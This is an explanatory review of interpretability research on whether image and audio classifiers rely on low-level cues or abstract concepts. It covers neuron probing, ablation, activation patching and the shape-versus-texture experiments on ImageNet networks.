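# Low-level features or abstract concepts: what neural network classifiers rely on, and how neuron analyses test it

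## What the question means and what would count as an answer

A neural network classifier is a computer program that gives a photograph, a recording or a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ski resort" or "glass breaking". Its rules for choosing a label come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until its labels mostly match those people gave to a collection of examples. Anyone with the program can read these numbers, but they are hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about what a trained classifier bases its answers on. It might add up simple properties of the signal, such as loudness, pitch, colour or texture, or it might first form an internal category, such as "airplane", and base its label on that.

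Two published conclusions seem to conflict. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, concluded that audio classifiers tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features, not by using high-level abstract concepts. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found single units in a scene classifier that detect objects such as airplanes, snow and trees, and argued that the classifier recognises each scene using a small number of these units. The conclusions could both be right, since one team studied sounds and the other photographs. But they would be hard to compare even if they concerned the same network, because each combines several questions that need different evidence.

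### Neurons, layers and ablation

A neuron, or unit, is one small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation for that input. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, a neuron repeats its calculation at every position in the picture, so its activation is a map of numbers.

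Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes as input the raw signal, which is pixels for images and the strength of each frequency over time for sound. Each later layer takes as input the activations of the layer before it. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the classifier's answer is the label whose neuron has the highest activation. The dispute is about the layers in between, called hidden layers. A "dog" neuron in the output layer is unsurprising if "dog" is one of the labels, since training puts it there. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found was interesting because no label in the training data named airplanes.

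Ablation means switching neurons off to see what the network loses. Bau and colleagues set a neuron's output to zero, then measure the network again without retraining it.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Suppose a neuron in an audio classifier becomes active whenever a smoke alarm sounds. One question is what information its activation carries. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes two measures of this. A response is sensitive to a feature if an observer can work out the feature from the response, and specific to it if little else affects the response. Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s) and specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), where s is the feature, r is the response, H is the uncertainty about a quantity, and I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about the other. Both measures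 run from 0 to 1.

The result depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter chose. Pohl and colleagues describe a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a response to redness will look the same. A neuron may also respond to inputs that were never tested. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) describes a neuron in a human patient that was shown roughly 100 pictures and responded selectively to those of the actress Jennifer Aniston. By one estimate, another 50 to 150 images would also have activated it.

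Whether the classifier's output depends on the neuron is a separate, causal question, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then froze the networks and trained a small second classifier, called a probe, to predict the tense of new sentences from the activations. The probes were right 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained with mixed tenses scored within about two points of that. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks used. In networks that started from random word vectors, tense probes reached only 60 to 63%.

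The opposite mismatch can also occur. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error. The network cuts each picture into patches and carries a separate set of activations for each patch through 12 layers, along with one extra set from which it computes the answer after the last layer. Huang and Chang copied activations from a run on one picture into a run on another and checked whether the count changed, a technique called activation patching.

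In the middle layers, they took a patch that held the same object in both pictures and copied its activations from a two-object picture into a one-object picture. This changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could read the count from such patches only poorly. The patches must have carried something about the count in a form that a simple probe could not read well, so a poor probe score does not show that the information is missing. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches did not change the answer. A good probe score therefore does not show that the network uses the information. The team tested 20 pairs of artificial pictures on a single network, which is enough to show that a network can contain information it does not use, but not how often this happens.

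A category may have its own neuron or exist only as a pattern across many neurons. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to something as specific as one's grandmother's face. The opposite extreme is a distributed code. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) defines this as a code in which no single feature tells the classes apart but a group of features does. A category stored as a pattern can be as abstract as one with its own neuron, so failing to find an "alarm" neuron is poor evidence that a network has no alarm category.

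### A test for "low-level" and "abstract"

One way to make "low-level" and "abstract" testable is to define them by what can change in the input while a neuron's response stays the same. Suppose a neuron responds to a photograph of a dog. If the response disappears when someone replaces the fur with another texture, the neuron was responding to texture. If the response persists through changes in pose, lighting and distance, and then when a drawing or the written word "dog" replaces the photograph, the neuron is responding to something much closer to the concept.

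Pohl and colleagues call this property invariance. A response to a feature s is invariant to another property n if changing n while s stays fixed does not change the response. They measure it as 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), which equals 1 when n explains none of the variation in the response r that remains once s is known. They consider invariance across the senses especially good evidence, such as a response to a location whether the subject sees or hears the event there. They are more cautious about interpreting its absence, because a brain might represent the same feature separately in vision and hearing. Invariance alone is not enough, because a neuron that never changes its output is invariant to everything. The response must also change when the category does.

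Low-level features and abstract concepts differ by degree. Buckner points out in *Empiricism without Magic* that perfect invariance can define a valid argument or the number of things in a set, but not a category like "chair", whose members share no fixed essence. He replaces it with graded tolerance to "nuisance variation", meaning changes that make a thing harder to recognize without altering what it is, typically size, position and rotation for images, and pitch, tone and duration for sounds. The classic example comes from the visual cortex of cats. Cells that Hubel and Wiesel named simple cells respond to an edge at one angle in one place. Complex cells take input from many simple cells and respond to the same edge over a range of places, so their response is slightly more abstract, though it is still a response to an edge.

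Neurons can tolerate different kinds of variation, so it isn't always clear which of two neurons is more abstract. One may tolerate shifts of position but not rotation, and another the reverse. Which variation counts as nuisance also depends on the category. Pitch is a distraction when recognising a spoken word but a useful cue when recognising an alarm. A snow detector seems abstract compared with a pixel but fairly basic compared with "ski resort". Some of the disagreement in the literature arises because researchers draw the line between basic and abstract in different places. Wu and colleagues counted "loud" as a basic description and "repetitive" as an abstract one, although a program can measure repetition in a waveform without identifying what made the sound.

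### Two networks that recognise an alarm

An invented example shows how these questions differ. Three cue neurons each output 1 or 0, one for whether a sound is loud, one for whether it is high-pitched, and one for whether it is repeated. The sound counts as an "alarm" when all three output 1.

Network A adds the three activations and outputs "alarm" when the sum is 3. Network B has one more hidden neuron, with the activation max(0, loud + high-pitched + repeated − 2). This activation is 1 when all three cues are present and 0 otherwise, and network B outputs "alarm" when it is 1.

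| Loud | High-pitched | Repeated | Sum in A | A's answer | Extra neuron in B | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | no alarm | 0 | no alarm |
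| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | alarm | 1 | alarm |

The networks agree on all eight inputs, and there are no others. Nobody could tell them apart by their answers, however long the test.

Both networks also make the same mistake. A smoke alarm two floors down is high-pitched and repeated but not loud, so the sum in A is 2, the extra neuron in B stays at 0, and both networks output "no alarm". A person would have recognised the alarm. Network B has a dedicated neuron for the category but is no more tolerant of a change in loudness than network A. Having a dedicated neuron and being abstract are therefore different properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

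Switching off the "loud" neuron stops both networks from ever answering "alarm", because the sum in A can no longer exceed 2 and the extra neuron in B can no longer leave 0. Each network is still right on seven of the eight inputs, because those seven are not alarms, so plain accuracy can be misleading after an ablation. If alarms and non-alarms are given equal weight, both networks' accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level. An experimenter could fairly conclude that loudness matters to both networks, but would be wrong to conclude that neither contains an alarm neuron, since B does.

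A probe on the three cue neurons doesn't distinguish the two networks either, because it can decode "alarm" perfectly in both by applying one threshold to the neurons' sum. According to *Use and usability* (2026), neuroscientists often call information "explicit" when a single further stage of processing can extract it. By that standard, the alarm category is explicit in both networks.

Examining the hidden neurons one at a time does distinguish the networks. If the eight inputs are equally likely, the formulas of Pohl and colleagues give the "loud" neuron a sensitivity to alarms of about 0.25 and a specificity of about 0.14. B's extra neuron scores 1 on both, and A's hidden layer has nothing like it. Switching the extra neuron off stops B from giving its alarm answer, while all three cue neurons still work correctly. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends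 single-neuron studies with a similar case, in which small networks learn different algorithms depending on one parameter, and the responses of individual neurons clearly show which algorithm each has learned.

Both steps are necessary. Suppose someone adds the extra neuron to network A but gives it a weight of zero in the final sum. A search will find a perfect alarm neuron, and removing it will change nothing. Or suppose network B has two copies of the extra neuron and either one is enough for the answer. Removing one copy again changes nothing, although the network was using it. Something like the second case happens in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which later parts of a network partly made up for a part that researchers had removed. So a drop after an ablation is better evidence that the network uses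 a neuron than no drop is that it doesn't. Even a drop doesn't show what the neuron computes. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (whether changing a component affects the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes). The "loud" neuron and the extra neuron in B are equally relevant to the alarm answer, but they compute different things.

The example is easier than real research in that its wiring is known in advance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on "exclusive or", a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. They then listed every subnetwork and found that 85 computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be read as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways. Networks that had to learn several functions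 at once had fewer explanations, which gives some hope for networks with harder tasks. But the team also found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. An experimenter can establish that a neuron exists and that the output depends on it, but it is much harder, and perhaps impossible with current criteria, to show that "it adds up cues" or "it has an alarm category" is the only description that fits.

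### Which evidence answers which question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank evidence on Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Observation shows that two things go together, and intervention shows that changing one changes the other. Counterfactual evidence, the highest rung, concerns what would have happened on a single input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung up, and they find that interpretability papers often use causal language to report observations. The table applies the same caution to the three questions about neurons.

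| Kind of evidence | What information is carried inside? | Does the output depend on it? | One neuron or a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary inputs | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Altered inputs | No answer | Yes, for cues in the signal | No answer |
| Controlled training data | Only with a probe added | Yes, for cues in the signal, if tests follow in which the cues vary separately | No answer |
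| Labels for single neurons | Yes, for the inputs shown | No answer | Can find a dedicated neuron, cannot rule out a pattern |
| Probe on a whole layer | Yes, if the probe can read the format | No answer | Only by comparison with the best single neuron |
| Removal of neurons | Only with labels added | Yes, though backup neurons can hide it | Partly, if removing one labelled neuron is enough |
| Weighted combinations of neurons, and the connections among them | Yes | Only if researchers also edit them | Can find patterns, though several descriptions may fit |

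## Altering images to find which cues a classifier relies on

The most direct way to find out what a classifier relies on is to change an image and see whether the classifier's answer changes. This doesn't require looking inside the network, and people can be given the same test. But it is hard to change one cue without changing others, and researchers have argued since 2018 about whether anyone has done so.

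Most of the experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

### The case for texture

In the mid-2010s, the usual account was that an image classifier detects edges in its early layers, combines them into parts such as wheels in its middle layers, and combines the parts into objects such as cars near the end. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, called this the shape hypothesis and contrasted it with a texture hypothesis, that the network relies mainly on surfaces such as fur or skin. Networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. This fits the texture hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, since a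 network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings because they are unfamiliar, whatever cues it uses.

To get around this, the team made cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one category and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which merges two pictures with the help of a trained network. For example, to combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin, a program runs both through the network. It records the network's activations at each position in the cat photograph, which preserve the picture's layout. For the elephant skin, it records only how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together, in a table called a Gram matrix, which contains no information about position. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its activations match both records as closely as possible. The final image has the shape of the cat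 and the texture of elephant skin.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 other images, three per category. All four networks in the study had classified every source image correctly. Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict.

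Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one for each category. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, had a shape bias of 22.1%. Three older convolutional networks, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, scored 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9%. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

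In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, but they still showed a substantial shape bias. In another, the team cut textures to fit silhouettes instead of using style transfer, and the networks preferred texture less strongly. A ResNet-50 trained on images given the textures of random paintings reached a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture is not built into the network's design.

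Baker, Lu and colleagues ran a similar test in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and gave them to VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. The network's top choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. When the team compared only the probabilities of the shape and texture labels, texture had the higher probability for 23 images and shape for 17. Shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the same group later wrote that networks classified such images by texture, which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

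Their more informative experiment separated local shape from global shape. It used six black silhouettes, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, for which VGG-19 had ranked the correct label in its top five. The team first cut up the silhouettes and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local edges but destroyed the overall outline. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six, and its answer for the scrambled shirt was "sweatshirt". People given one second to look could name only 23% of the scrambled objects. The team then kept the overall outline but gave it a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these objects, while VGG-19 got none right and ranked the correct label 96th on average.

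Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, but not the whole shape. Six images is a very small sample. The sawtooth edge may have added a misleading cue as well as removing useful ones, because VGG-19 often classified the jagged objects as curly-haired dogs. The scrambling result is stronger evidence for their conclusion, since a network that needed the whole outline should have failed on those images as people did.

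A network can classify images surprisingly well from small patches alone. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that each output of its last convolutional layer depends on one small square of the image. They built versions of this network, called BagNets, with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for images 224 pixels wide. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each square and turns them into a score for each of the 1,000 labels. It averages the scores over all the squares and chooses the label with the highest average. Since an average is the same in any order, the network cannot use the arrangement of the squares. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

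With 33-pixel squares, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%. With 17-pixel squares it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. A BagNet adds up the scores of its squares, so anyone can look up which squares produced an answer. The evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from human fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The evidence for "book jacket" came from lettering, and the network made mistakes on T-shirts with writing on them.

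BagNets prove that local features are enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks work the same way. To test that, Brendel and Bethge blanked out well-separated parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the loss from removing all the parts is exactly the sum of the separate losses:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

Here x is the image, ℓ is the score for a label, and δᵢ is the change to part i. VGG-16 followed this rule fairly closely for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks followed it less closely, so the effect of changing one part depended more on the rest of the image.

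Brendel and Bethge also scrambled images into textures. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images very hard to recognize. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the scrambling method preserves statistics of a network's activations. The method also doesn't work for ResNets, so the evidence that ordinary networks behave like BagNets is much stronger for VGG-16 than for its successors.

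### What is wrong with cue conflict

Shape bias became the standard measure of whether a vision network uses shape, but critics have since found problems with both the images and the way the score is calculated. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the textures also carry colour and pieces of shape. This is partly because Geirhos and colleagues counted anything as a texture if its statistics are the same all over the image. Their bottle textures, for example, were photographs of many bottles side by side. If a network answers "bottle" to an image made from one of these photographs, the test counts this as a texture answer, even though the outline of a bottle may appear in the image many times.

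Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, including the white background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that collects evidence from every position will therefore find more for the texture category. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this effect by removing the texture from the background. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks. The rise was about as large as the one from training a network on images with painted textures, even though the networks themselves were unchanged. This is strong evidence that the original score partly measures how much of the image each cue covers.

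People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased the human results towards shape. The control in which people tried to answer by texture doesn't rule this out, because it used the same icons.

People may also have avoided the texture categories because they couldn't make them out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed cue-conflict images to 22 people and asked them to name both categories in each. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The textures may have been harder to recognize because style transfer defines texture by a network's activations rather than by anything people perceive.

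Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias, as a ratio, doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network that gets 80% and 20% right has the same score, though it recognises both cues ten times as often.

The other complaint is that an ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only those that belong to the 16 categories. Rabbits are not among the 16, so if a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat". Averaged over a range of convolutional networks, this restriction raises accuracy from 4% to 20% for shapes and from 21% to 30% for textures. With all the labels allowed, about three-quarters of the answers match neither cue. The restriction affects the original claim less than it affects accuracy, because ResNet-50's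 shape bias is 22% with the restricted labels and just under 20% with all 1,000.

ResNet-50 classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, and the critics don't dispute that. But a photograph of a real cat has both the shape and the fur of a cat. Testing which cue determines the label when the two conflict gives weak evidence about how much the network relies on either one when they agree.

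### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, which tests shape and texture on separate images. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each category has 300 images. To make a shape image, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. The team removed poor images by hand. People recognised 99% of the shapes (kappa 0.98) and 87% of the textures (kappa 0.80).

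The score uses the network's full ranking of labels. If the correct label has rank r, the image earns 1/r, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The shape score is the average over the shape images:

Shape-Sens = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

where N is the number of images and r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i. The texture score, Texture-Sens, is the same average over the texture images. The table compares these scores with the older measure for a BagNet and for several ResNet-50s that differ only in their training.

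| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ordinary images and images with painted textures | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, trained on blended and partly erased images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
| ResNet-50, trained on images with strong adversarial changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

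The ordinary ResNet-50 recognises shapes and textures about equally well here, which is quite different from a 78% preference for texture. The last row best illustrates the problem with ratios. Adversarial training, which uses images with pixel changes calculated to mislead the network, more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures. Training on blended and partly erased images improved both scores considerably but hardly changed shape bias.

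REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its contours may miss three-dimensional form and that its textures probably retain some shape. They also validated the benchmark partly by checking that it gave the results they expected, such as a stronger preference for shape after shape-focused training. The expected effects were no longer statistically significant when they used categories with less distinctive shapes and textures, so the results depend heavily on the choice of categories.

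How a shape is drawn also affects the result. Baker and colleagues gave VGG-19 outlines of 40 objects, and its top choice was wrong for every one. On the contour images in REFINED-BIAS, the same network has a shape score of 0.61. These newer images include contours inside the object and come from ten categories selected for having distinctive shapes. Neither result shows how well VGG-19 uses shape in general.

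Testing the cues on separate images can show whether a network recognises an hourglass from its contours alone, but not how much the network uses those contours in a normal photograph, where it also has glass, sand and a background to go on.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues studied that question by suppressing one cue at a time in normal photographs. They took 50 images from each of Geirhos's 16 categories and made four altered versions of every image. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts global shape, and using a 6 × 6 grid disrupts local shape as well. A bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges, suppresses texture. Converting the image to greyscale removes colour.

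Twenty people each saw only one version of any image, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical grid of written category names, which avoids the problem with the icons, or clicked "not clear". A network counted as correct if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a fraction of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
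|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

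ResNet-50 with basic training loses about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three-quarters without local shape. People also find the 6 × 6 shuffle the hardest of the four, but they handle it much better than this network does. CLIP is close to people in every column. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the gap between them must come from training. However, modern training recipes often include erased or pasted patches, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones.

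In an image 224 pixels wide, the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels across and those of a 6 × 6 grid about 37. ResNet-50 can still classify images cut into the larger pieces but mostly fails with the smaller ones. The "local shapes" it needs therefore seem to be bigger than 37 pixels but often small enough to fit within 75. They could be ears, wheels or handles. This agrees with what Baker and colleagues found when they scrambled silhouettes. It also suggests that networks in the cue-conflict tests may have been responding to local shapes within the supposed textures, which is the explanation Burgert and colleagues favour.

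The title of their paper is still stronger than the evidence, because the treatments were not equally severe. By the team's own measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. This must explain some of the difference between 0.80 and 0.28, but nobody knows how much. A filter strong enough to remove most of the texture would also damage the shape, so it may be impossible to match the severity of the treatments exactly.

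The 800 photographs were also unusually easy. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose the images that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence, which probably contain several good cues, so that losing one does little harm. When they ran a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, it kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. The loss of more than a third of its accuracy without texture suggests that texture matters too, although 88% of the categories depended more on local shape. The exceptions included zebra, spider's web and stone wall, as one might expect.

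Shuffling also leaves a grid of false edges across the picture. To estimate their effect, the team laid the grid lines from a shuffled image over the intact original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone cut ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and the full shuffle cut it to 0.07. False edges could therefore account for about half of the loss at that grid size, although the lines also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 was much less sensitive to the lines, scoring 0.91 with them and 0.35 with the full shuffle.

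Kim and colleagues applied the method to networks trained in various ways and found that it did not detect the shift towards shape that shape-focused training should produce. Their criticism assumes that such training works as intended. Still, two careful attempts to repair the cue-conflict test don't always agree.

Unlike cue conflict, cue suppression works for images without familiar objects. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical datasets and five satellite or aerial ones. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the score on unaltered images. The medical networks varied a lot, but most depended heavily on colour. The exception was a network for chest X-rays, which are grey. The networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture and colour, and less on local shape, than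 the networks for everyday photographs did.

These differences make sense, since a field or a residential area has a characteristic texture but no particular outline. Relying on texture is a shortcut in a cat classifier but may be the right approach in a land-use classifier. The results also mean that we can infer little about convolutional networks in general from one combination of network and data, such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

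### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

Shuffling an image shows what a network loses when the arrangement of parts is wrong. Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can only answer correctly by using the arrangement. Each item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. At each step, the method computes changes that would make the current image look more like a wolf. It also rearranges the image's pieces and computes changes that would make the rearranged image look more like an elephant. It then puts the elephant changes back into the original order, combines them with the wolf changes and applies the result. After many steps, the pieces form a wolf in the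 original order and an elephant when rearranged.

The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine animal categories. A network's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both pictures correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, so it would score zero. Random guessing among the nine categories would get both pictures right in one pair in 81 (about 1.2%).

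The 86 networks' scores ranged from near zero to almost the human level. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained in the standard way on labelled images, scored 23.6% (17 of 72 pairs). SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8% (56 pairs). Their accuracies on ImageNet were 76.4% and 75.0%, so two networks can do about equally well on ordinary photographs but differ greatly in their ability to use the arrangement of parts. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, which is low but well above chance, so such networks have some access to global shape.

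A network might use new local cues that appear where the pieces meet, rather than the whole image. BagNets are a good check on this because the small squares of the image they use can straddle the joins but cannot cover much more. They scored between 1.4% and 5.5%.

Differences in training data and scoring may have affected the comparison between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. The anagrams are in the style of paintings, and SigLIP's training set of captioned web images probably included more paintings than ViT-B/16's. SigLIP also matched each picture to written category names, while ViT-B/16 ranked the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which Doshi and colleagues grouped into the nine animals. Familiarity with paintings is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because networks trained on images with painted textures had much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but scored little or no better on the anagrams.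 Across all the networks, the correlation between anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by restricting attention, the step in each layer, or block, of a vision transformer that lets the activations for one image patch draw on those for other patches. They studied DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, which had an anagram score of 61.1% and divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one block at a time, they let each patch draw only on patches within one or two steps of it. The anagram score fell sharply when they did this in the middle blocks. When they instead allowed only the distant patches, the score barely changed.

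DINOv2 therefore needs communication between distant parts of the image, mainly in its middle blocks, to recognise the anagrams. The same restriction had less effect on ViT-B/16. This fits ViT-B/16's lower score on the anagrams, although that score also had less room to fall.

A comparison of activations supported the same conclusion. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer trained with captions, two pictures made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two pictures made from different pieces. In the later layers, two wolves made from different pieces had more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. By the end of the network, sharing pieces made no difference to the similarity. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity more than the animal shown did, right up to the last layer.

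### Why shape is not yet a category

Global shape, like texture and local shape, is a property of the picture, so a high anagram score does not show that a network is close to having the concept of a wolf. A program can trace an outline, or record which parts lie next to which, without any information about what the object is. A network could pass the anagram test by comparing each picture with stored outlines.

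EVA-CLIP treats the two wolves as similar although they share no pieces, which is the closest these results come to evidence that a network relies on a category. But the two wolves still share the general shape of a wolf. To test whether the network relies on the category or the shape, an experimenter would have to change the shape as well, for example by using a wolf curled up asleep or a wolf's face from the front. These benchmarks change only the surface, the background or the arrangement of parts, and a correct answer always depends on some visual feature that the experimenter has left in place.

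Poor results are just as hard to interpret. ResNet-50 keeps only 28% of its accuracy when local shape is removed. It might merely add up features such as ears, wheels and handles, or it might use the ears to activate an internal "cat" neuron and then base its answer on that neuron. As with the two alarm networks described earlier, we can't tell which from the answers alone.

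## Controlling the training data to see which features are learned

Nobody knows exactly how well shape, texture and colour each predict the label in an ordinary collection of photographs. If a network trained on ImageNet relies on texture, this may be because training favours texture or because texture predicts the label better in those photographs. Researchers build their own training data to separate these two explanations.

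In the usual design, two features both predict the label during training. Suppose every triangle is red and every circle is blue. A network trained to tell them apart could learn colour, shape or both, and any of these would let it classify new images of the same kind perfectly. The experimenter then removes the correlation between colour and shape, for example by giving the test objects random colours. If accuracy falls to chance when colours are random but stays the same when shapes are random, the network relies on colour alone.

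### When an easy feature beats a reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination. From these 100,000 images they sampled training sets in which two of the features always went together. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets and then measured how well probes could read each feature from the activations. Colour was much easier to read than shape when those two went together, and shape was easier to read than texture when those two did. In some layers of AlexNet, the less readable feature was harder to read than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

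The ranking matched how well probes could decode each feature from untrained networks, whose weights are random. The networks seem to have built on the features that were easiest to extract before training. Shape ranked above texture here, whereas ImageNet networks favored texture in the cue-conflict experiment, so such rankings probably depend on which shapes and textures the experimenter uses.

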